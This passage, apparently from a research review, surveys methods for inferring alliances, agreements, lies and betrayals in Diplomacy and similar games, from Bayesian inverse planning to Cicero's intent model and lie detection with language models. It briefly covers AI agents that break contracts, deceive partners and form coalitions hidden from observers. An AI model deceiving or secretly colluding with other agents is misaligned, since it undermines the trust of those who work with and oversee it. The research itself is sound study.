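For two chefs, the prior mattered much more than learning from actions. Chefs who never updated their beliefs were only about two steps slower, while those who learned from a uniform prior were 15 steps slower. Learning mattered more with three chefs, and in the kitchen where two separated chefs had to agree on one of several ways to make the salad. When Wang and colleagues paired each method with the other four, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the version with a uniform prior 48.8, so much of Bayesian Delegation's lead in the table came from being paired with chefs using the same method.

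In *Too Many Cooks*, a shorter paper from a year earlier, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed the chefs' abilities one at a time. Chefs who could infer each other's sub-tasks but not plan jointly sometimes got stuck, each waiting for the other to pass. Chefs who could do neither sometimes did as well or better, because they went ahead without waiting. Inferring what a partner is doing can therefore make coordination worse if the agent cannot plan jointly.

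An observer of Diplomacy could treat "take Holland" and "defend Belgium" as sub-tasks. The observer would expect the French support if England and France are both allocated to taking Holland, and would expect the French army to hold if France is allocated only to defending Belgium. However, Bayesian Delegation assumes cooperation, because the chefs all receive the same reward. It would help an observer work out what allies are doing once there is reason to believe that they are allies.

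### The "Imagined We"

Partners can also fail because they choose different goals. *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) models a team whose members must settle on one of several equally good goals. Each agent imagines that a single mind, "We", controls the whole team, and infers that mind's goal from what the team has just done. No such mind exists, and each member has its own version of "We". The idea draws on Gilbert's account of people who are jointly committed to a goal "as a body".

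At every step, the agent picks a goal at random according to its current beliefs about what "We" want. It works out a joint plan for that goal, does its own part, watches what everyone does and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. For example, a hunter might start out thinking the team is equally likely to be chasing either of two stags. If the team's next movements have a probability of 0.4 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second, the hunter's belief in the first goal rises to 0.8. As the hunters respond to one another, their beliefs about what "We" want tend to converge.

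Tang and colleagues compared the model with 11 groups of three people who hunted one, two or four stags on a screen without talking. The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters did best by chasing one together. The comparison model, *reward sharing*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated hunters that all received the same reward but did not represent a shared goal. The two models were identical with one stag, so any difference with more stags came from how they handled the choice between goals.

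The reward-sharing hunters did steadily worse as the number of stags increased, even though Tang and colleagues had trained them separately for each number. The Imagined We hunters' performance did not change significantly. People did better with four stags than with one or two, perhaps because they sometimes left two hunters to finish a catch while the third went after another stag. The Imagined We model could not do this because it always treated the three hunters as one team.

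Tang and colleagues also measured how much each team concentrated on one stag. With two stags, the Imagined We teams were the most consistent, followed by people and then the reward-sharing teams. With four, people and the Imagined We teams did not differ significantly. The paper contradicts itself about the reward-sharing teams in this condition, where they are the most consistent according to its results section but less consistent than the others according to its discussion.

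In a further test, a model hunter took the place of one person in recorded games. The Imagined We hunter chose targets more like the original team's, but the people in the recordings could not react to it. A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), had people and models play together live and found that the Imagined We hunters could cooperate with people, while the reward-sharing hunters could not. A demonstration on the paper's project page shows a model hunter chasing the same prey as one person, switching to another just as the second person joins in, and then settling on the same prey as both people.

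That sort of correction is slower in Diplomacy, because players see one another's orders only after each turn, whereas hunters can adjust continuously. England and France could spend several turns with different ideas of what "We" are doing. An observer using the model would also have to add the possibility that there is no "We". Otherwise the model, like Kosoy's, would assign a shared goal even to two players at war.

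### Too many structures to check

If each player belongs to one team or plays alone, three hunters can form only five team structures, while seven Diplomacy players can form 877. Diplomacy players can also belong to several coalitions at once, as when France helps England against Germany and Italy against Austria. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) represents this by letting each agent choose any non-empty set of the available coalitions. Seven players can form 120 different coalitions of two or more, which can be combined in 2^120 ways, or about 10^36. An observer who considered only whether each of the 21 pairs was cooperating would still have about 2.1 million structures to compare, and the right one may change every turn.

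The likelihoods are also hard to compute. To turn an order's value into a probability, a planner must compare it with the value of every alternative, and Diplomacy has far too many joint actions for that. Shum and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both note that their methods scale poorly as the number of agents grows.

Sampling can reduce the number of structures an observer has to examine. Shum and colleagues suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a program starts with some structure and repeatedly proposes to add or remove one link between players. It always accepts a change to a more probable structure, and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one. After two French supports, for example, an alliance between England and France is nine times as probable as its absence, so the program would accept a proposal to remove the link between them one time in nine. Over a long run,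 the program visits each structure roughly in proportion to its probability.

A learned policy can replace the planner. A network that predicts orders one unit at a time, as DipNet does, can calculate the probability of a complete set of orders for 34 units from about 26 numbers per unit, or about 884 in total, without comparing every combination. To compare hypotheses, a researcher could draw several hundred sets of French orders from the network and score each set twice, once by France's prospects alone and once by the combined prospects of France and England. The formula with β would convert the first scores into likelihoods under parallel interests and the second into likelihoods under an alliance.

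The samples have to be large enough to estimate how often uncommon moves occur. If France gives a certain support 5% of the time, 100 draws will contain five on average, but often only three or as many as seven. If the support has a likelihood of 0.30 under an alliance, it should multiply the odds of an alliance by 6, but estimates from these samples could range from about 4 to 10. The network's training data can also bias the result. Human games contain many alliances, so a network trained on them will predict some friendly supports even when the researcher uses it to represent players without an agreement. This makes the supports look like weaker evidence of an alliance than they are.

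Likelihoods estimated from human games may also be wrong for other kinds of players. According to Dharna and colleagues, Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced people usually avoid, including all-out play that was also a strong bid for the alliance it preferred. A network trained only on human games would probably classify such moves as hostile.

An alliance can also be a matter of degree. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers how altruistic each agent is, along with the rewards it seeks for itself, and can combine records from several groups. Combining records would be useful in Diplomacy, because a player who wants Germany weak and a player who wants England to prosper may give the same orders in one game but different orders in another, where they have different neighbours.

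Keeping only the most probable answer is risky, whichever method an observer uses. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) warns that a single best estimate of other agents' goals can lead to overconfident and unsafe decisions, and instead draws samples from the full range of plausible goals. Suppose England would gain one centre by trusting a true ally and lose two by trusting a false one. After a single French support, an alliance is the more probable explanation, with a probability of 0.6. But England would still lose an average of 0.2 centres by trusting France (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2).

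### Tests on games with hidden teams

Researchers can check these inferences more directly in games where the teams are secret but fixed. In Avalon, Good players try to complete quests and Evil players try to sabotage them. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAIL, an agent that plays on the Good side and tries to identify the two Evil players among six. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 games estimates how suspicious each player's quest and voting record is. A second component combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are Evil, and a language model adjusts the prior probability that each player is Evil based on the players' conversation.

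Good teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games on average against four types of AI opponent, one of which played at random. Teams of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won 71%. Three GRAIL agents and a human partner won 10 of 15 games against human Evil players, while three agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini, also with a human partner, won 4 of 15. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). GRAIL's estimates of who was Evil were less certain against human opponents, which Rahimirad and colleagues attribute to people being better at deception than language models.

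Training can also improve a language model's own inferences. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models more accurate at identifying Avalon players' teams from public transcripts.

Avalon's rules make the problem easier. In a five-player game with two Evil players, suppose a quest by Alice and Bob fails, and then one by Carol and Dave fails. Each pair must include an Evil player, so Eve must be Good. Diplomacy doesn't fix the number of alliances or keep players on the same side, so an alliance between England and France doesn't rule out another between France and Germany.

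### An ally who plans to attack

The observer can divide the alliance hypothesis between a faithful ally, who will keep supporting England, and a false ally, who will give exactly the same orders for two turns and attack England on the third. The observer might split the prior of 0.2 into 0.15 for a faithful ally and 0.05 for a false one. Both give the support with a probability of 0.30.

| Orders seen | Faithful ally | False ally | Parallel interests |
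|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| One support | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Two supports | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 |

The faithful ally remains exactly three times as probable as the false one, as in the prior, because both would give these supports with equal probability. More supports of the same kind would not change this ratio. The two supports have raised the probability that France is a false ally from 0.05 to 0.225, because they have made parallel interests less likely. As Wang and colleagues put it, "multiple intentions can produce the same action". Better planning models and larger samples cannot overcome this limit. The observer needs evidence that the two kinds of ally would produce with different probabilities.

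One possibility is unit placement, which Xu and colleagues count among the signs of aggression in no-press play. A French fleet in the English Channel can attack London, so a false ally has more reason to send one there than a faithful one does. Suppose the probability of this move is 0.10 for a faithful ally, 0.40 for a false ally and 0.20 under parallel interests. If France makes this move after the two supports, the probability that it is a false ally rises to 0.51 and the probability that it is a faithful one falls to 0.38. But the fleet could also be there to help defend Belgium, and a careful false ally might delay the move until the last moment.

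Costly exposure can be evidence of good faith. If France sends its armies east and leaves Brest and Paris open to England, it takes a risk that makes more sense for a player who expects the alliance to last. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied how people interpret vulnerability in everyday life. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck can bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or leave. The model treats the pair as one "we-agent" that weighs its desire for the food against effort and discomfort:

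discomfort = risk × (1 − *I*)^γ

*I* is the intimacy of the relationship, and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Biting from the same burrito is therefore more uncomfortable for colleagues than for close friends. Participants who read that a pair had done this judged the relationship to be more intimate. They drew a weaker conclusion if the pair badly wanted the food or if a knife was hard to get, since either would help to explain the choice. In the experiments on food and relationships, the model's predictions correlated at 0.987 with the average judgements. A simpler model based only on discomfort predicted the direction of the judgements correctly but not the effect of these other explanations.

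The same caution applies to an exposed border. If Italy is attacking Marseilles and France needs every unit in the south, an empty Brest is weak evidence that France trusts England. Chen and colleagues also point out that a model with a single "we-agent" leaves out differences between the two people's beliefs, so it could not represent an alliance in which only France knows that an attack is coming.

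When the players are AI systems, researchers may be able to study their internal representations as well as their moves. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for coalitions in agents' internal representations because important coordination may not be visible in their actions. Such a method might distinguish two programs that give the same orders for different reasons, but finding a group is a different task from finding one member's plan to betray it.

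A change in incentives can also help distinguish a faithful ally from a false one. If England's fleets sail north and leave London undefended, a false ally has a reason to attack early. If France passes up the chance, it looks more faithful, though it may be waiting for a better one. With artificial players, a researcher could vary how well England defends London across copies of the game and record how often France attacks. Even if France had not yet decided what to do, and so had no hidden plan to discover, the researcher could still measure how weak London's defence must be before France breaks the alliance.

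## Detecting agreements from messages and predicting which will be kept

In full-press games, an observer who can read the private messages can look for the promises behind the orders. Kulkarni and colleagues first detect the agreements that two players seem to have made, then score each one by how much sense it makes for both players to keep it. Both steps use only what happened before the players revealed their orders, so the orders can be used to check the predictions.

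### Agreements and coalition structures

An agreement between two players consists of two orders, one for a unit of each player. The coalition structure represents each agreement as a line between the two players, with a higher weight the more likely they seem to keep it.

Game theorists have more often divided the players into separate groups, which would put France in only one. In the graph, France can have lines to both England and Germany. If France has promised them different orders for the same army, it must break at least one promise. The players can renegotiate every turn, so each turn has its own graph.

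Defining an agreement as a pair of orders leaves out some common promises. In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which introduced Cicero, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) note that players also agree to refrain from certain actions and make promises about future turns. In one of their sample messages, Austria offers Germany a deal to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia demilitarised. No single pair of orders captures that deal, because Austria can keep it by giving an army in Vienna almost any order except a move into those two provinces.

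### Cicero's intent model

Kulkarni and colleagues detect agreements with a model built for Cicero, an AI that played full-press Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero chose its moves first and then wrote messages to match. Its designers therefore needed examples of human messages paired with the moves behind them. They defined the *intent* of a message as the orders that the sender and the recipient would most probably give if neither wrote again. An intent is narrower than an intention because it covers the planned orders but not the goal.

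Game records contain players' messages and orders but not their intents, so the Cicero team trained an *intent model* to infer them by predicting a player's orders from the position and the conversation. The orders players gave are an imperfect guide to what a message meant, because the sender may have lied or later changed plans. To allow for changes of plan, the researchers gave the model the conversation only up to the message in question.

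To reduce the effect of lies, they removed from the model's training data the 5% of turns that a separate dialogue model rated most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". When they used the intent model to label a message, they also added a line from each player confirming that they had entered the orders.

Brown and colleagues tested these steps on 194 messages for which they had written down the matching orders by hand.

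| Version of the intent model | Predictions that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the added confirmations | 93% |
| Trained only on turns that looked truthful | 97% |

The final figure shows that the model can identify the orders a message refers to, but not that it can recognise an agreement, because the added confirmations stated that both players had accepted. A proposal to move from Munich to Burgundy would count as correctly read even if the other player later refused it.

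### Finding the agreements

Kulkarni and colleagues examine one unit at a time, in one conversation between two players on one turn. GPT-4o lists the provinces the players mention. The intent model then gives the probability of each possible order for the unit, first without the turn's conversation and then with it. They discard the unit if the two powers are too far apart to cooperate, or if its most likely order involves none of the provinces mentioned.

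For the remaining units, the decision comes from a *logistic regression*, a simple statistical model that turns several numbers into a probability. Its inputs are the probability of the unit's most likely order before and after the conversation, and the *entropy* before and after, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the possible orders.

Suppose the intent model gives French support for the attack on Holland a probability of 0.05 before the players talk and 0.80 afterwards. The jump suggests a deal but isn't enough by itself, because a conversation about Russia might also change the predicted orders in Belgium. Requiring the players to mention a relevant province removes many such false signals, but the method can then miss a deal if England asks only for "the same help as last time" and France says yes.

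Kulkarni and colleagues took their 140 games from the website webDiplomacy. They randomly chose five of the games with at least 250 messages and labelled them by hand. These games provided 16,962 cases, of which 444 (2.6%) involved an agreement. A detector that never found an agreement would therefore be right 97.4% of the time despite being useless.

For this reason, the paper reports *precision*, the share of detected agreements that are real, and *recall*, the share of real agreements that the method detects. The F1 score combines the two:

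F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the method on 80% of the labelled cases and tested it on the other 20%. If those test cases included 20% of the agreements, there were about 89 to find. The last two columns of the table use that estimate.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreements found, of about 89 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
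| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 42 | 119 |
| Classifier using the intent model, without the filter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 40 | 53 |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 43 | 25 |

All three methods found roughly the same number of agreements, but the hybrid raised far fewer false alarms. The test was small, with about 68 detections, so sampling error alone means the hybrid's true precision could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.75. The uncertainty is probably larger, because all the cases come from five talkative games whose players may have had their own ways of making deals. The GPT-4o result is also out of date as a guide to what a language model can do alone.

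### How many agreements players kept

Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the hybrid on the remaining games. Among 415,001 cases it detected 11,008 agreements, and the unit carried out the agreed order in 8,344 of them (75.8%). Each unit is counted separately, even though an agreement is defined as involving two units. If France gives the promised support but the English fleet goes elsewhere, the French half counts as kept and the English half as broken.

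With a precision of 0.63, only about 6,900 of the detected agreements would be real. In the other 4,100 cases there was no promise to keep, but the player may still have given the expected order for other reasons. The rate at which players keep real agreements depends on how often that happened, so it may differ from three-quarters.

| False detections in which the unit gave the expected order anyway | Real agreements kept |
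|---|---|
| 35% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 76% | 76% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 100% | 62% |

A high figure in the first column is plausible because the expected order is the one the intent model rated most probable. The method also misses about half of all agreements. If the missed agreements are mostly vague, players may break them more often than the ones it detects.

Training on truthful turns helps at this stage because a model has to interpret a false promise as a promise in order to detect it. A model trained on every turn might learn how liars write, predict that they will attack, and miss the agreements that players went on to break. But the lie filter was crude and removed only one turn in twenty, so the detected agreements may still include too few broken ones.

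### Each player's own version of the game

Whether a player keeps an agreement depends partly on what that player knows. If France has privately promised Germany to hold in Belgium, England can still expect French support, because it has not seen those messages. *Hypergame theory* deals with such cases by giving each player a separate version of the game.

In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) describe several levels of hypergame. At level 0, everyone sees the same game. At level 1, the players see different games and do not realise it. At level 2, at least one player knows that others may see the game differently. Their example is a match of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed. They compare it to a classic analysis of the fall of France, in which the two sides also perceived the situation differently. Kulkarni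 and colleagues use level 2, so each player has a view of the game and of how the partner sees it.

An action is *subjectively rationalizable* if it is a best response, in the player's own version of the game, to what the player expects the others to do. The player must also think that each of the others is choosing a best response to their own expectations, and so on.

For example, suppose a move to Holland is worth 1 to England if France supports it and 0 otherwise, while a move to Norway is worth 0.6 for certain. If England thinks the probability of French support is 0.9, Holland is the better choice. If England had read France's messages to Germany, it might have lowered that probability to 0.3 and chosen Norway. The move to Holland is therefore subjectively rationalizable, although a better-informed observer would advise against it.

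Sasaki (2014) warns in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* that the concept often rules out very little. In the paper's main example, one player chooses between *a*, *b* and *c*, and believes that the opponent sees the game below. The first number in each cell is the player's payoff and the second is the opponent's.

| | Opponent plays *x* | Opponent plays *y* | Opponent plays *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
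| Player plays *a* | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player plays *b* | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player plays *c* | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither side randomises, the only Nash equilibrium is for the player to choose *c* and the opponent *z*. But the opponent could also reasonably play *x* when expecting *b*, or *y* when expecting *a*. The player's true payoffs differ slightly from those in the table, so that *b* earns 3 against either *x* or *y* and *a* earns only 2. This rules out *a* but leaves both *b* and *c*, whereas an equilibrium analysis would have predicted only *c*.

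Sasaki's concept also applies only to games played once, whereas Diplomacy players revise their views after every turn. Trencsenyi and colleagues find that practical applications often simplify hypergame theory. Kulkarni and colleagues also simplify it, by giving an agreement a score instead of checking whether keeping it is a best response.

### Scoring an agreement

The score of agreement α for player *i*, whose partner is *j*, is

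wt*ᵢ*(α) = V*ᵢ*(α) × B*ᵢ*(α)

V*ᵢ*(α) is the player's prospects if both partners keep their agreement, and B*ᵢ*(α) stands here for the player's belief that the partner will keep it. An outside observer multiplies the two players' scores to get the weight of the line in the graph.

To calculate V*ᵢ*(α), Kulkarni and colleagues fix the two agreed orders and draw the remaining orders of all seven players from a model trained for Cicero. They then compute the resulting position and use a value network to estimate the player's prospects in it. The value of the agreement is the average of these estimates over many draws.

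They describe these models as products of a method called DORA, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues introduced in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). A program using DORA plays against itself. On each turn it picks a small set of promising orders for every player, finds an approximate Nash equilibrium among them, and updates its estimates from the result. The method has no theoretical guarantee in a game with seven competing players. A DORA program trained without human games did poorly when it played against six programs based on human play, although six DORA programs easily beat one program of that kind. The value of a deal therefore depends on the conventions the other players follow. The version Brown and colleagues describe for Cicero stayed close to human play, which makes it better suited to judging deals between people.

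The belief B*ᵢ*(α) comes from the intent model and the conversation between the two partners. It is meant to compare how likely the partner is to give their unit the agreed order with how likely they are to give it another one. The accompanying text describes an estimate of likelihood, but the published formula, read literally, only counts the possible joint actions that keep the agreement and ignores their probabilities.

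Suppose France's prospects under the Holland deal are 0.18, meaning that it can expect 18% of the final score, and it believes with a probability of 0.9 that England will move as agreed. England's prospects are 0.20, and it believes with a probability of 0.7 that France will give the support. The weight is then

(0.18 × 0.9) × (0.20 × 0.7) ≈ 0.023

Even if both players were certain of each other, the weight would be only 0.036. The paper calls the weight a likelihood, but it is not the probability that the players will keep the deal. It can rank different deals over the same units in one position, but it would favour deals between strong powers over equally reliable deals between weak ones.

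The score also leaves out what happens to a player whose partner breaks the deal. Suppose France is considering two deals. For each, the partner has a 0.6 probability of keeping the deal, which would give France prospects of 0.20. If the partner breaks the first deal, France's prospects are still 0.16. The second deal leaves Brest open to attack, and a betrayal would reduce France's prospects to 0.06. Both deals score 0.12, but France's expected prospects are 0.184 under the first and 0.144 under the second, so it has more reason to back out of the second.

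Training on truthful turns helped to detect promises, but it is a disadvantage when predicting which ones will be kept. A model that treats messages as truthful will tend to overestimate the chance that a persuasive liar keeps a promise.

### Can the score tell kept agreements from broken ones?

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the score on 7,434 of the detected agreements and on some they had labelled by hand. For each agreement, they generated alternatives by giving the same units different orders, then ranked the agreement and its alternatives by score. An agreement earned 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. One version of the measure gave credit only for first place, and another only for the top five. A good method should give kept agreements a high average and broken ones a low average. For comparison, they also ranked the agreements with Cicero's value model, which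 does not use messages.

| Agreements | Value model | Score, first place only | Score, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected automatically, kept | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Detected automatically, broken | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Labelled by hand, kept | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Labelled by hand, broken | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The value model ranked kept and broken agreements about equally, so the position alone was not enough to predict which agreements would be kept. The full score clearly separated the two groups.

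The figures for the hand-labelled agreements may rest on very few cases. The paper gives 0.9444 and 0.9722 for the kept ones, which is what 18 agreements would produce if 17 ranked first and one ranked second. The figures for the broken ones would result from four agreements, with one ranked second and three outside the top five. Larger samples could also produce these numbers, but Kulkarni and colleagues do not state how many agreements they used.

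The automatically detected agreements give a better idea of how useful the score is. If players kept 75.8% of these too, they kept about 90% of the agreements in first place and about 52% of those in lower places. The score can therefore pick out agreements at risk. But a rule that predicted "kept" for first place and "broken" for everything else would be right only 74% of the time, slightly less often than always predicting "kept".

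The two stages are also not independent, because both use the same intent model. The first stage looks for the order that the model rates most probable after the conversation, and the second uses the model to estimate whether the partner will give the agreed order. A detected agreement therefore starts with a higher estimated probability than the alternatives. A more demanding test would rank the agreements by the intent model's probabilities alone. If that did just as well, multiplying by the value of the agreement would add nothing.

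### Agreements that the messages do not show

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that players make all their agreements in the recorded messages. But two friends might make a deal by telephone, and players can also make offers through their orders, as they do in no-press games. The method can also miss recorded deals, because the intent model receives only the current turn's conversation. If England and France agree in the spring to support each other for two turns and do not mention it again, the model receives no message about the agreement in the fall.

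Researchers can avoid having to infer agreements from messages by having players record them in a fixed form. *Agent Madoff* (2019) presents a Diplomacy program for a competition in which players propose specific orders to one another and accept or reject them. Every deal is on record, but the software does not allow players to break one, so the games provide no evidence about trust. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplomacy agents that agree on contracts, including some that deviate from them.

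Simpler games can record both a promise and the decision to keep it. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a board game in which two players agree to exchange resources and then choose how much to hand over. In the standard equilibrium for such a game, neither player keeps the agreement, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how far people actually do. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate which coloured chips to give each other and later have to answer "true" or "false", with a reason, when asked whether they will honour the deal. In one example, the agent honours the deal because it expects the other player to do the same in return.

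An observer who can design the games may not need messages to detect coalitions. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2025) shows how to identify a coalition structure by giving agents a series of games, each with a suggested strategy for every agent, and observing which agents would prefer to deviate. The number of games needed grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. This method cannot be used on finished games, because the observer has to choose which games the agents play.

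### Why a set of deals is not yet a group plan

Even a perfect graph of two-player agreements could miss what a larger group is planning. Suppose Turkey has 16 centres, and Austria, Italy and Russia want to stop it from reaching 18. Turkey has an army in Bulgaria, supported by another in Constantinople. The three partners plan to move an Austrian army from Serbia to Bulgaria with support from an Italian army in Greece, while a Russian fleet in the Black Sea attacks Constantinople to cut the Turkish support.

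| Partners who do their part | Strength at Bulgaria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Italy and Russia | 2 against 1 | Austria takes Bulgaria |
| Austria and Italy | 2 against 2 | No unit moves |
| Austria and Russia | 1 against 1 | No unit moves |
| Italy and Russia | No attack on Bulgaria | No unit moves |

If Austria arranges all this in separate conversations, the graph will have lines from Austria to Italy and to Russia, but it may have none between Italy and Russia, even though they depend on each other.

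The scoring method would probably undervalue both deals. For the deal between Austria and Russia, it fixes their orders and draws the Italian orders from a model. If the Italian support appears in only 20% of the draws, the attack fails in the other 80%, and the deal looks poor. The same happens to the deal between Austria and Italy if the Russian attack rarely appears in the draws. The model may partly correct this because it has learned which orders tend to go together in human games, but it does not use the messages in which Austria recruited the third partner.

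Cicero's designers faced a related problem, because Cicero predicted the other players one at a time. In an example from Brown and colleagues, France and Germany have privately agreed that France will enter either the Ruhr or Munich with German support, but Cicero does not know which. If each choice is equally likely, separate predictions will match the French move with the wrong German support half the time. Cicero therefore sampled 1,000 joint actions and gave each one the weight

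*w*(*a*) = P(*a*) / ∏ P(*aⱼ*)

The weight of a joint action is its probability under a model that has learned how players' orders go together, divided by the product of the probabilities of each player's orders taken separately. If France and Germany each have two equally likely options and always match, each matching pair has a weight of 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2, and each mismatched pair has a weight of zero.

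This correction recovers which orders fit together, but not the agreement behind them. Cicero's intents cover only the actions of a message's sender and recipient. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues considered including third parties' actions, but noted that richer intents are harder to label and to plan with.

A graph of separate deals also leaves out conditions. Italy may have promised its support whatever Russia does, or only if Russia attacks Constantinople. Both promises produce the same line in the graph and, if everyone cooperates, the same orders. But if the Russian fleet leaves the Black Sea before the attack, Italy would still support Austria under an unconditional deal, but would use its army elsewhere if it was relying on the three-player plan.

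The graph also leaves out the group's goal. Suppose the Turkish army leaves Bulgaria. Partners who want to contain Turkey will move on to Constantinople together, but if Austria only wanted Bulgaria, it may stop there or attack the Italian army in Greece.

An observer could extend the method by treating the attack on Bulgaria as one agreement among three units, and fixing all three orders when estimating its value. Seven players form 35 possible trios, each with many combinations of units, so the observer would have to use the messages to choose which ones to examine. To show that the three players share a plan, the observer would also have to show that the larger agreement predicts their orders better than the two separate deals do, especially on turns when one partner cannot do its part.

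## Deception and betrayal between allies

When a player fails to do its part in a plan, its partners may call it a traitor whatever the reason. Researchers studying betrayal have to separate three things. A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead. A *broken agreement* occurs when a player's orders don't match what the player had agreed to do. A *change of mind* occurs when a player means to keep an agreement but later decides not to.

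Suppose France tells England that the French army in Belgium will support the English fleet's move to Holland. France could instead use the army to support the German defenders.

| French plan when France sends the message | French order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support England | Support England | An honest promise, which France keeps |
| Support England | Support Germany | A change of mind, which breaks the agreement without a lie |
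| Support Germany | Support Germany | A lie and a broken agreement |
| Support Germany | Support England | A lie, although France ends up keeping the agreement |

An observer who has only the orders sees only the middle column. With the messages as well, the observer can tell whether France kept its word, but not whether it lied. That requires evidence of what France planned when it made the promise.

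Even a clear mismatch can be innocent. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, point out that a player may enter an order by mistake, or may attack an ally and then falsely claim it was a mistake. Players can also deceive without saying anything false, for example by keeping quiet about a deal with Germany.

Researchers have two main ways to learn about players' plans: asking players to label their messages as true or false, and asking them to record their intended orders before the turn ends. Both methods rely on players being honest with the researchers, and neither works well for a player who has not yet decided what to do.

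### Friendships that end in an attack

Niculae and colleagues had the orders and 145,000 messages from 249 online games, but no labels identifying betrayals. They looked for friendships, defined by repeated mutual support, that ended in at least two hostile acts. A hostile act could be invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy. They counted the player who committed the first hostile act as the betrayer.

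"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal" matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. It compared only the messages players exchanged before their last act of friendship, when the victim was still cooperating. Betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships, and used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. In one exchange, Austria called a German proposal "a perfect plan" and promised to follow through, then invaded Germany.

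These differences were too small to be much use as a warning. A classifier that used them to judge whether a season came from a doomed or a lasting friendship was right for 57% of 1,375 seasons, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common type. Niculae and colleagues treat the victims as no better than chance at foreseeing betrayal, because every victim in the data was still helping the betrayer. But some victims may have been suspicious and helped anyway because they had no better option.

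A second classifier was trained to identify the season just before the last friendly act in friendships that ended in betrayal. Such seasons made up 14% of the data. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for a rule that flags every season. As the attack approached, victims made more plans and requests, and betrayers became less polite.

Niculae and colleagues suggest two explanations for the changes in politeness. A betrayer who has already planned the attack may use politeness to deceive the victim. Alternatively, a partner's impolite requests may make the friendship less valuable and so hasten its end, in which case the betrayer may have changed their mind about the alliance. The study cannot determine which is more common because it defines betrayal by what players did, not by what they had promised or planned.

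### Messages that players labelled as lies

In the twelve games studied in *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020), senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages, or about 5%, as lies.

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) later sorted these lies by type. Only 286 were mainly about moves. Others included false excuses and feigned loyalty, which an observer could not detect by comparing promised and actual orders.

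Recipients were poor at spotting lies. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the recipients with language models on 915 messages from one of the games. In the best method, GPT-3 made an initial guess, which GPT-4 criticised and then revised. The two GPT-4 figures below are calculated from the percentage improvements reported in the paper.

| Method | F1 score for lies |
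|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | About 0.22 |
| The recipients | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, revising GPT-3's guesses | About 0.30 |
| The model that Peskov and colleagues trained on labelled messages | 0.32 |

Banerjee and colleagues ran these experiments in 2023, so the scores do not show what current models can do. Three expert players also critiqued GPT-3's guesses. Their advice helped GPT-4 less than its own advice did, even though the experts could see the orders that followed each conversation.

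The messages that senders label as lies can be almost entirely different from those that experts judge deceptive. In a sample of 1,611 messages from their own games, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) found 75 that the senders had marked as lies and 16 that experts judged to be deceptive. Only three were in both groups. Some of the 13 that only the experts identified look like changes of mind. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there. If the label was sincere, France broke an agreement but did not lie.

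### Offers that look too good to be true

The 2025 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues tries to detect lies by asking who would gain from them. Its method, CTRL-D, converts a message into a proposal, such as "you attack Holland and I will support you". It then uses Cicero's value function to compare the players' prospects under different choices. The result is three numbers:

- *Bait* is how much the recipient gains by accepting the proposal instead of following their own plan, if the proposer keeps the promise.
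- *Switch* is how much worse off a recipient who accepts will be if the proposer breaks the promise.
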